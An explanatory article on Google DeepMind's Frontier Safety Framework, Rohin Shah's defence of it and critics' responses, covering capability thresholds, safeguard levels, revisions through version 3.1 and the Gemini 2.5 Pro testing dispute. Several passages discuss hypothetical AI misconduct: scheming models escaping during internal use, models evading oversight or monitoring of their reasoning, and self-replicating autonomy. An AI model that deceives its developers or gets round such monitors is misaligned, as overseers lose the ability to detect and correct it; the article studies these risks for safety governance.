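# Rohin Shah's public defence of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

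## The May 2024 framework and Stein-Perlman's critique

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's published procedure for spotting and handling severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, issued the first version on 17 May 2024 and has revised it since. Two competitors already had similar documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, and OpenAI had a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Under all three, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them as its models improve, and puts safeguards in place before the danger arrives. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, so much of the argument about them is over how far a company binds itself by publishing one.

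Rohin Shah leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, which credits him and seven colleagues with developing the first FSF. The framework's first detailed critic was Zach Stein-Perlman, who less than three weeks earlier had launched AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what AI companies do about safety. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He and Shah argued on LessWrong, a public forum where AI safety researchers, including some who work for the companies under discussion, post essays and answer one another in the comments.

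### What the first version contained

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is seven pages long, acknowledgements included. Its central notion is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. To set a CCL, the company's researchers traced the main paths by which a model could do harm in some area, then looked for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to play its part. They arrived at seven CCLs in four areas:

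- Autonomy has one, for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.
- Biosecurity has two. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and the second if it could help someone with a doctorate or better develop a new one.
- Cybersecurity also has two, one for automated attacks and one for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated attack, for example on critical national infrastructure.
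- Machine learning research has the last two. The lower is a model that could greatly speed up work at a leading laboratory, say by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The higher is a model that could automate the whole research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

The definitions are brief. The one for automated cyberattacks reads, in full: "Capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture." Google DeepMind acknowledged in its rationale that people with modest skills can already break into such organisations. The worry is that automation would make the attacks cheap and let someone run them at scale.

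The company planned "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model was approaching a CCL. Each would have a "pass" condition, and a model that met it might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The company aimed to run a round for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run.

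Effective compute combines the computation used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the computation of the last one, using methods that get three times as much out of each unit. Effective compute has then risen sixfold (2 × 3), so a new round of tests is due. Google DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits a simple case in which the model and its training data grow by the same factor, since the square root of six is about 2.45.

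The spacing of the tests only works if each warning comes early enough, so the company wanted a "safety buffer" between the point where the warning triggers and the point where the model would be dangerous. Suppose a model would reach the cyberattack CCL at 60 units of effective compute. The warning must then trigger by 10 units, a sixth of that level. A model tested at 9 units may not trigger it, but the next test is due at 54 units, where the warning triggers shortly before the model reaches the CCL.

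The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on a figure, 60, that nobody knows. Google DeepMind had to choose tests that it was "confident" a model would pass in time, and it said the underlying science was at an early stage. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, a report for the news site Semafor on the day of release, Albergotti (2024) called the paper "light on technical details" about how the company would conduct the evaluations, and doubted that anyone yet knew whether the technology was good enough.

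Google DeepMind described two scales of safeguards, which it called mitigations. Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can remove the protections the developer trained in. They have five levels, starting with industry-standard practice at level 0. Level 1 tightens access controls. Level 2 stops people outside the core research team from accessing the raw weights on their own authority, with exceptions for business need. At level 3, developers who keep that access must work on hardened, closely logged machines. At level 4, the weights are generally inaccessible to any person, even to several acting together.

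The framework has four levels of deployment mitigations, which limit what users can get a model to do. Level 0 is ordinary safety training and filtering. Level 1 applies the industry's usual safeguards to the specific dangerous ability. At level 2, the company sets a target for how robust the safeguards must be and releases the model only after a red team (testers who play the attacker) has shown that the safeguards meet it. Level 3 calls for high confidence that nobody can access the ability, which the company described as an open research problem.

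The company did not link the ladders to the CCLs. It did not say, for example, that a model at the cyberattack CCL requires security level 2. When a model passed the warning tests, the company would "formulate a response plan" based on the results, the CCL in question and the intended deployment setting. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), added that such a plan should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks, since stronger safeguards may slow innovation and narrow access. It called the framework exploratory and said the company aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025.

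### Aims without promises

The next day Stein-Perlman (2024) went through the framework almost line by line in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. His main finding was that it contained no commitments, and he was right about the wording. The framework often uses the word "aim" and never uses "commit". The verb "commit" appears in the announcement by Dragan and colleagues, but there it refers to Google's older AI Principles. Even the testing schedule, the framework's most concrete element, was something the company was "aiming" for.

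Stein-Perlman's deeper complaint, beyond vocabulary, was that the FSF was too imprecise to commit to, even if the company had wanted to. Google DeepMind could have promised to run the tests on schedule, but not to respond to the results in a given way, because it had tied no safeguard to any result. An outsider who learned that a model had passed the cyberattack warning test could not have worked out what the company was now required to do, beyond writing a plan.

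One passage in the FSF, which Stein-Perlman did not discuss, softens his charge. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning point before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else take additional steps such as more precise warning tests. The stated purpose was that no model should reach a CCL without appropriate security, and that no model at a CCL should be deployed without appropriate deployment safeguards. This is a fairly strong statement of intent, but it doesn't really answer the charge, because the company still decides what counts as "appropriate" after seeing the results and can take additional steps instead of pausing.

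Internal deployment, meaning the company's use of a model within its own walls, was another gap. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the word "deployment" covered it. Ordinary usage and the focus on misuse suggested that it did not, while the presence of machine learning research among the danger areas suggested that it did. The point matters because a model that can automate AI research may do its most consequential work inside the laboratory, before any customer touches it. If the safeguards apply only on release, they arrive too late for that risk. (Shah replied in the comments that the word meant external deployment unless otherwise stated.)

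He was disappointed by the security ladder too. At every level below the top, some staff could still access the weights alone, whereas Anthropic had said almost a year earlier that it was introducing two-party control, which prevents anyone from doing so. He acknowledged that Anthropic had not announced that it had finished this work, and that reducing the number of people with access matters less than ensuring that those people cannot send the weights elsewhere. He also took the label "status quo" on level 0 to describe Google's own position, which surprised him because he had assumed Google was already at about level 2 or 3.

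Stein-Perlman found very little about openness in the framework. The company did not commit to publishing test results, or even to announcing that a model had crossed a warning threshold. It was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies", and ways to involve independent outsiders. Risks from a model that itself acts against people, rather than being misused by a person, appeared only under future work.

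The details about testing did seem reasonable to him, which he had expected because the company's safety team had published a good paper on dangerous-capability tests two months before. He thought the four areas were well chosen and the CCL definitions, though thin, captured the right dimensions of risk. Six of the seven thresholds felt high to him, in that a model reaching any of them would be a very big deal. But he declined to call them too high, because he thought nobody can judge a threshold without knowing what safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches it. That is fair, and it follows from his main complaint, that the framework did not link test results to safeguards, which made the rest of it hard to assess.

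### The comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

Stein-Perlman ended with short verdicts on the other companies, giving little justification and admitting there was no consensus on them. He called Anthropic's RSP "promising" but said it lacked tests and safety practices for ASL-4, one of the higher AI Safety Levels on the company's scale. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "unpromising". He thought its thresholds were much too high and noted that it did not address internal deployment and that OpenAI had failed to publish the risk scorecard when it released GPT-4o. He said Meta had nothing comparable, and that Microsoft had described a joint safety board with OpenAI but given almost no details.

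A commenter objected that this was unfair to OpenAI. The commenter argued that OpenAI had at least given its best guess about the hardest cases, on a risk scale from "low" to "critical", while Anthropic had left its hardest level blank and was rated better for it. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic's existing level, ASL-3, was reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds were not, that Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment, and that Anthropic at least knew about the gap and acknowledged it.

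Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* supports his last point and weakens one possible excuse for the FSF. Google DeepMind said it kept the framework loose because the research was young. Anthropic said much the same about its own policy, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". Yet it defined two levels from the start and committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A company can therefore be unsure which safeguards are right and still promise to decide before a given point. Google DeepMind wrote only that it would develop plans linking CCLs to safeguards as its understanding improved.

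### Why separate promises from plans

Stein-Perlman still thought it helpful for companies to talk about plans they could not guarantee. Ideally, he wrote, a company would make hard commitments, also describe what it expects to do, and clearly distinguish the two. But he wrote that "with no commitments, DeepMind shouldn't get much credit."

Stein-Perlman gave his fuller reasoning in *AI companies' commitments*, a post for AI Lab Watch. He argued that announcing a good practice draws attention to it, makes the company more likely to follow through and may lead competitors to copy it. An announcement loses much of this benefit if readers cannot tell whether it is a promise or a forecast. If the company later changes course, it can say that it only described an intention, and critics have no commitment to hold it to.

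Stein-Perlman argued that companies could make promises despite the technology's uncertainty if those promises were conditional. A company that doubts the danger can still promise to adopt a safeguard if a particular warning sign appears, and the promise requires little of it if the sign never does. If a measure would be burdensome and useless for one company acting alone, the company could promise to adopt it once it had assurance that its rivals would too. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer published that September, described the general form, in which a company names a capability in advance together with the measures it must take if a model turns out to have it. The first FSF specified the capabilities in some detail but hardly any of the measures.

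The timing may explain some of this. Stein-Perlman guessed that Google DeepMind had rushed to publish something before the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments were to host on 21 and 22 May. He had heard that the safety team had better and more detailed plans. He hoped that these only needed polishing and that leadership was not blocking them, though he offered no evidence either way.

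On the summit's first day, Google was one of 16 companies that signed the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would keep risks below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. By the next summit, in France, they were to publish a safety framework showing how they had done this. The pledges were voluntary, and companies could change their approaches if they gave public reasons. Even so, the pledges covered much of what Stein-Perlman had found missing from the framework Google had published four days earlier, which did not contain the word "commit".

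In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that part of him thought the commitments were amazing, and about the best anyone could expect short of every company adopting a specific RSP. But people spoke of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies with safety plans, and as far as he could tell, almost nobody checked what the plans contained or whether the companies followed them. "If a company makes a basically meaningless RSP," he warned, "people might not notice."

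## Shah's answers in 2024 and how critics responded

Shah answered Stein-Perlman in the comments under *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. He said he loved that Stein-Perlman had actually read the document in detail, then quoted particular criticisms and replied to each. Stein-Perlman answered in the same way and amended two footnotes of his post. In the footnotes he credited the corrections to "a DeepMind senior staff member", but in the thread he attributed the first to "Rohin".

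### Two corrections to the reading of the text

Shah explained that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, because most AI researchers use the word that way. Stein-Perlman accepted this but was unhappy that anyone had needed to ask. Two weeks earlier, he had sent a senior employee of the company advice on writing such documents. His first suggestion was to make clear how any promises about deployment applied to internal deployment. He thought this was easy to do, but OpenAI had also done it badly.

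The reply settles what the word means and confirms the gap Stein-Perlman had suspected. By default, the deployment safeguards begin at release, so they don't cover an unreleased model, even if Google's own engineers use it every day. Shah pointed out that level 2 of those safeguards did discuss internal use, and that the machine learning research CCLs and many others "will require thinking about internal deployments". Stein-Perlman replied that he hoped DeepMind would do that thinking and make appropriate commitments.

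Shah's other correction concerned Stein-Perlman's complaint that the company said nothing about testing models after release. A released model can become more capable without further training as people find better prompts and build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. Shah said that he and his colleagues had meant "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" to cover this too, and he blamed poor wording. Stein-Perlman welcomed the correction with a one-word reply, "Yayyy!"

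This was Shah's most useful reply because it described a safeguard that was not in the text. But it was an employee's comment on a forum, and the company was only aiming to keep the schedule he described.

### Security measures at Google

Stein-Perlman had compared Google's security ladder unfavourably with Anthropic's plan for two-party control. Shah doubted that Anthropic had meant to claim that nobody at all could access the weights alone. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company has to trust that company not to look at the weights, and a rule for the developer's own staff does not bind the cloud company. Cryptographic methods could in principle hide the weights from the cloud company, but Shah highly doubted that anyone was using them, because they are very expensive. Stein-Perlman thanked Shah and described himself as "pretty ignorant on this topic".

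Stein-Perlman may have conceded too easily. Shah showed that two-party control is weaker than Stein-Perlman had made it sound, but a measure can be worth taking even if it leaves one gap. Shah also did not explain in his reply why Google would let individual employees keep access to the weights at every level except the last.

Stein-Perlman had also been disappointed that the ladder dealt mostly with access to the weights. Shah answered that the framework focused on measures that would *increase* Google's protection against someone copying the weights out, so it left out many measures the company already took. He gave a programme against insider threats and advanced red-teaming as examples, both from level 3 of an interim report by RAND, an American research institute. He added that he did not know the details himself.

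Stein-Perlman did not respond to this point. If Shah was right, Google's security was better than its "level 0" label suggested, which would explain part of what had surprised Stein-Perlman. But outsiders had only Shah's word for it, and he was relying partly on other people's knowledge.

### Misaligned models inside the company

Stein-Perlman maintained his criticism about internal use. He worried most that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, would escape while the company was using it to develop AI. He noted that level 2 mentioned only "internal access of the critical capability", which sounded to him like a person misusing the model.

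In a reply written on its behalf, the framework's team agreed with him that the deployment safeguards addressed only misuse. The team said the framework as a whole focused on misuse, and that it had started with deliberate misuse because this seemed likely to appear first. Risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, would need more work, as the company had said under "Future work".

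That is a reasonable way to order the work, but it does not answer the criticism. The deployment ladder included no safeguards for a case in which a model automating AI research inside the company turned against its developers.

Two other commenters expected competitive pressure to lead companies to use such models internally whatever the risks. One thought a company could still limit the danger by applying existing methods very carefully, mainly "control", meaning measures that should prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. This commenter guessed that the risk could stay below 5% for models at ASL-4, a level Anthropic had not yet defined, and that getting it below 1% would probably take something stronger. The other worried that a company with a rival one to three months behind would not invest enough in control. Neither offered data, and the first FSF did not contain the safeguards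 they discussed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less worried about the timing. In his review of 18 June, *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, he accepted that if a current model is safe to release, it is also safe to keep unreleased. But he argued that a much more capable model could be dangerous before anyone decided to deploy it, if it could communicate with testers or reach other computers. He wanted the company to define the point at which it would start treating models that way. He also wanted it to check for misalignment now, or at least specify how it would.

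### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz thought any framework was far better than none, because people can criticise and improve a plan once they can read it. He also gave Google credit for explicitly covering the whole company in the FSF, whereas OpenAI's framework did not apply to Microsoft, with which OpenAI shared its models. But he agreed with Stein-Perlman that the document was "weak and unambitious", and said it fell short of his expectations.

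Some of his reasons were new. He compared the three companies' testing plans. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold rise, and OpenAI at every doubling. He wrote that, by outside estimates, OpenAI's rule could require up to eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Eight doublings are a 256-fold increase, and Google DeepMind's rule would require about three rounds over the same range.

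Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would test that often. But longer gaps make a company rely more on the theory that abilities grow smoothly with compute, and he thought a sixfold gap was "at best pushing it". He welcomed the three-month checks but saw no reason to expect that checks timed by the calendar would reliably catch problems.

He thought the CCLs were so high that he asked whether he was looking at the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. He said a model at the autonomy threshold would already be "a five alarm fire", and he called the higher machine learning threshold "the singularity". He described the security he would want at each level, but said he didn't know what DeepMind would do: "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans."

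A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post had raised another problem with high thresholds. If even "level 1" of a dangerous ability is that far off, the company may add few safeguards before a model reaches it. The commenter guessed that existing defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) were already too weak for a model slightly below the first biosecurity threshold. Shah's replies did not address this.

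Mowshowitz read the framework too generously on one point. He wrote that if a model reached a CCL before the safeguards were in place, "they promise to halt development and deployment until that is fixed". Google DeepMind had promised neither to halt nor to take any of the other options it had left itself. Mowshowitz did note a little later that the testing schedule was only an aim. Stein-Perlman had good reason to ask companies to distinguish intentions from promises, since even a reviewer this attentive mistook one for the other.

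### Why the company made no commitments

Shah did not dispute that the framework lacked commitments. He wrote that Google DeepMind wanted to use it for some time first and fix any problems, because the science was "in early stages" and best practices would have to change as the company learned more. He said the company was running dangerous-capability tests anyway and had published results in its technical report on Gemini 1.5, its latest model at the time.

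He added that, "given recent updates in AGI safety overall", he was happy that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones they were willing to make. He didn't say which updates he meant. He may have been thinking of OpenAI, which Mowshowitz accused in his review of breaking a very public commitment to give computing power to superalignment, its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

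A company that intends to keep its promises has good reason to make few of them, and Shah later built a general case on this. It is not an adequate answer to Stein-Perlman, who had said only that a company without commitments should not get much *credit*, which can be true even if the company has good reason to be careful about promises.

The argument from early science also supports less than Shah needed it to. It is a good reason not to promise a particular safeguard years ahead, since the company may discover that the safeguard is useless or that another works better, but it is a much weaker reason not to promise to keep testing, which Stein-Perlman had said the company could do. If Google was already running the tests and publishing the results, promising to continue would have been a small further commitment. Even if the tests need replacing or the sixfold interval turns out to be wrong,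 the company could have promised to test at least that often, using the best tests available at the time.

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarised their teams' recent work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, first posted on LessWrong on 20 August. They wrote that commentators had "accurately" pointed out the lack of commitments, and again attributed it to the early state of the science. "But ultimately," they added, "what we care about is whether the work is actually done."

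Google DeepMind had run and reported tests on Gemini 1.5 that Shah and his colleagues considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. The company had also published results for Gemini 1.0 and for Gemma 2, a smaller model, and they were proud of "currently setting the bar on transparency around evaluations". They said that working out which safeguards should go with which critical capability level (CCL) was a high priority.

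It is fair to ask whether the work gets done, and on testing Google DeepMind had a decent answer. Stein-Perlman had himself noted in May that the company published test results for its recent releases. But tests that find no extreme risk use only the first half of the framework. The critics' main complaint was about the second half, which covers what the company does when a test finds such a risk, and Google DeepMind had no work to show on that yet.

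Shah and colleagues also stressed that the FSF had to cover many products across Google, whereas other companies might have a single chatbot and a service for outside programmers. They presented this as proof that the approach can work in a large technology company. A commenter in May had instead seen it as a difficulty, because if several major teams and dozens of research projects were all fine-tuning a model just below a threshold, it might be hard to make sure they all complied.

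Under the August post, a reader asked whether the team was confident that it would have enough time to put security measures in place, since vetting systems and secure supply chains take a long time to build. The question went unanswered. The safety buffer is vulnerable to this problem because the company measured it in effective compute rather than time. If effective compute rises sixfold in eight months and a new vetting system takes a year, a warning test can work perfectly and still come four months too late, unless the company stops and waits.

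### "A baseline of zero"

The most forceful response to the August summary came from the LessWrong user aysja, who found the lack of commitments "really alarming" and was frustrated that the authors had dismissed the concern. The comment quoted Google DeepMind's statement that it would formulate a response plan once a model passes the warning tests. A reader learns from this only that the company will respond in some way. The authors had said that best practices would evolve, but aysja saw no reasonable practices for them to evolve from, only "a baseline of zero".

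In the same comment, aysja asked when the science would be mature enough for companies to make commitments, and what had to happen first. She or he also asked what the researchers hoped to learn that would make it demonstrably safe to keep building more powerful models. These questions were pressing, aysja argued, because Google DeepMind might create AGI within a few years. Without answers, the companies seemed to be asking for a blank cheque for as long as they saw fit.

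aysja also thought that if the science is too early for anyone to know how to make these systems safe, and the results could be catastrophic, that is a much better reason to avoid building AGI than to avoid making promises about it. In aysja's view, companies that build it anyway should be able to state exactly what would make them stop, and none had yet managed to.

The question about timing does not depend on whether Google should be building AGI at all, a larger dispute that Shah and his co-authors were not trying to settle in a paragraph about the FSF. Someone who is glad that Google is building AGI can still ask what would end the "early stages". The company had given a target date of early 2025 for implementing the framework, but no date or condition for committing to anything in it. It could have set a condition, as Anthropic had done for defining ASL-4.

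aysja was no admirer of Anthropic's policy either. Under the RSP, if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and then analyse, among other things, whether the test had been overly conservative. In aysja's view this sort of wiggle room made the policy "pretty ineffectual". That is a problem for Stein-Perlman's remedy as well as for the FSF. A company can write "commit" throughout a document and still decide for itself, after the fact, whether a test result counts.

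Anthropic had also used a version of the early-science argument in a letter about SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. It argued that such a young field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". aysja replied that a company can also be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and has an incentive to play down the risk. Anthropic was at least defending voluntary commitments against legal requirements, whereas Shah and his co-authors were using the argument to explain why there were no voluntary commitments yet.

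Shah did not reply to aysja's comment on the summary. Google DeepMind researchers answered other readers in the same discussion, including in a long exchange about the technicalities of debate, a method for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. When Shah and colleagues reposted the summary on their team's site in October, they again said the commitments were missing because the science was at an early stage. They still did not say when that reason would no longer apply.

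## The framework after 2024, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google DeepMind has revised the FSF three times. Shah was one of the five main developers of version 2.0, which came out on 4 February 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. In late September 2026, Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that 3.1 was still the newest edition. The revisions answered several of the 2024 criticisms but weakened the wording on some points.

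### Linking safeguards to capability levels

Stein-Perlman had mainly complained that Google DeepMind tied no safeguard to any test result. In version 2.0, the company recommended a security level for each misuse CCL, using a scale from RAND. It recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help a poorly resourced actor towards a mass-casualty attack, or greatly reduce the cost of serious cyberattacks. It recommended level 3 for models that substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate the whole research process.

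These were recommendations for "the field of frontier AI", so they described what every developer should do but did not promise anything about Google's own security. The company also adopted RAND's security principles but not its list of concrete measures. An outsider could now say which security level a dangerous model called for, which nobody could in 2024, but would still struggle to tell whether Google had reached it.

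For deployment, the company replaced its tiered safeguards with one procedure. Staff would develop safeguards for a model that had reached a CCL and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, which others could assess. The company would make the model generally available only after a governance body had found the case adequate. This rule was firmer than anything in version 1.0, but "general availability" excluded releases with significant restrictions and those not intended for production use. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended the rule to external deployments in general.

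The thresholds became harder to check. In version 2.0, a model reached one cyber CCL if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, and the lower AI research CCL gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. Version 3.0 has neither number. Its cyber CCL instead requires enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as sharper, because they single out the threats that need the strictest governance. But an outsider can estimate a cost reduction more easily than an expected harm whose size the company has not specified, even if harm is arguably the right thing to measure, since a tenfold saving matters little if the attack fails.

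Version 3.0 also added a CCL for harmful manipulation, covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company called this CCL exploratory and recommended only security level 2, arguing that such harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommendation for weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Possible measures include background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Stein-Perlman had objected in 2024 that individual employees could access the weights on their own. The company mentions measures to prevent this only at level 3, which it says "may include" them.

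Version 3.1 also introduced the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for "significant but not severe" harm. It partly answers the 2024 worry about high thresholds, because it brings risk assessment and safeguards forward. The two TCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might evade human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed them but pointed out that the weapons TCL differs from the corresponding CCL only in the word "significant", and that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

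### Misalignment and internal use

In 2024 the team behind the framework agreed that the framework's deployment safeguards addressed only misuse. Version 2.0 added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It set two critical capability levels (CCLs). A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when the monitor is no longer enough, and Google DeepMind listed safeguards for this level as future work.

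It also said developers should test such monitoring with "control evaluations", which check whether the monitoring would work even if the model were trying to get round it. Some of Stein-Perlman's commenters had hoped companies would use this method.

Version 3.0 was less firm. Google DeepMind called its misalignment section "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 was firmer again. It reused the first CCL's definition almost word for word for the new Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, and the company said it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of models that reach that level. If the company judges the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring.

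That improves the procedure, but the second CCL has no counterpart in version 3.1. The first CCL is now a threshold for less-than-severe harm, although its definition still describes a model that might significantly undermine human control. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called this arguably the most important TCL to get right and its definition "notably vague".

The company did more to close the gap on internal deployment. From version 3.0, it required a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached an AI research CCL. Version 3.1 changed "large scale" to "high-risk" use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. The new criterion seems better, since a few copies of a model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands of copies summarising documents. The company still exempts "further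 development" from these deployment safeguards.

The table shows how the wording changed on four points that the critics had raised.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "intend to evaluate" the most powerful models "regularly" | "conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment" | "conduct a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" |
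| Pausing | A response plan "may involve" putting work on hold | No mention of a hold; lists conditions for acceptable risk | No mention of a hold; lists conditions for acceptable risk |
| Monitoring for misalignment | Named as the safeguard for the first CCL | "may be applied" | "will be applied" if the company finds the internal risk unacceptable without it |
| Telling governments about an unmitigated danger | "aim to share information" | "aim to share information" | "aim to share relevant information" |

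Google changed version 1.0's "would put on hold" to "may" in version 2.0 and later removed it. The later conditions for acceptable risk imply that Google should not proceed with a model that fails them, but Google decides whether a model fails. The company has also become less specific about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, while version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI reviewer noted that readers cannot tell who can block a deployment.

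### The clause about other companies

In the introduction to version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced that version, explained that security is a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them. If two companies have equally dangerous models and one protects its weights poorly, a thief will steal those weights, and the other company's security will have barely reduced the danger to the world.

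Critics objected that this made Google's Seoul pledge meaningless. Version 2.0 appeared the week before the summit in France, which was the deadline for publishing a framework. One critic asked whether the Seoul text contained an exception for companies whose rivals were doing worse, and whether a policy with such a disclaimer could count as keeping the pledge. The clause probably didn't break the pledge, which allowed publicly explained changes of approach. But the framework fulfilled the pledge poorly, because Google had reserved the right not to adopt its own protocols.

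Stein-Perlman had himself suggested that companies could promise a costly measure on condition that their rivals adopted it too. Google's clause looked similar but did not commit the company to anything if the condition was met. Google did not specify which rivals counted or how similar their protocols had to be. The clause also covered the whole framework, although the argument about stolen weights applies mainly to security. Precautions that stop a misaligned model from damaging Google's own systems are useful regardless of what other companies do.

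Version 3.0 omits the sentence but keeps the idea in its conditions for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similarly capable models, even if it falls short of the recommended level. It can also consider whether a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less danger. Version 3.1 keeps both provisions. The reasoning about added danger is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all.

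### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published the model card, which reports a model's test results and limits, more than three weeks later, in mid-April. The first version did not mention outside testing. An update mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They objected that the report was late and that Google had not said, even after reporters asked, whether any government had taken part in the testing. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it said it had shared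 the model with the institute only after the March release.

The strength of the accusation depends on the promise in question. The signatories had promised to assess risks "including before deploying" a model, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could argue that it did not owe the institute early access. The Seoul text also set no deadline for public reports. One commenter defended Google on that ground in an online discussion but, after reading the charges in detail, accepted that on balance the company had not fully complied. Google's defence is weakest on its silence about governments, because companies were supposed to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all, and Google could have done so in a sentence.

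### Testing before each launch

Shah has argued that a company need not run its dangerous-capability tests before every launch if its safety buffer is wide enough and it tests often enough to stay inside that buffer. Suppose a company designs its tests to give a sixfold buffer, and in January it finds that a model is below every warning threshold. In March it launches a model with twice the effective compute. The January results cover the new model, so testing again just before the launch would add little.

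How often that is depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows thirtyfold a year, a sixfold rise takes ln 6 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.53 years, or a little over six months. At tenfold a year it takes more than nine months, and at a hundredfold less than five. The growth rate is very uncertain. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, because it includes improvements in algorithms that researchers have to infer from incomplete evidence.

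Version 1.0 also called for tests every three months. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it rises about 2.3-fold in three months, so this rule would have required roughly two rounds of tests for each sixfold rise. A round in January or February 2025 could therefore have covered a launch in late March. But version 2.0, which was in force by then, contained neither the sixfold nor the three-month figure, so outsiders had no published interval to check Shah's argument against.

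The argument is a reasonable defence of when Google runs its tests, but not of publishing the results late. If anything, it makes the delay harder to justify, because a company that launches a model based on earlier tests already has the results on launch day and could publish them then. Outside testers are also still needed before release to check the company's claim that the buffer is wide.

Google has since moved towards the critics on timing. Under version 3.1, a full assessment comes before a new model's first external deployment, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The rule for later versions of the same model became looser. A material increase in performance was enough to require a further assessment under 3.0, but under 3.1 the company must also believe that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

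Its reporting has improved considerably too. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has sections on the FSF assessment and on independent external testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz says the report is 217 pages long. He praised its length but found it frustrating because he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

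### Whether the law now requires Google to follow the framework

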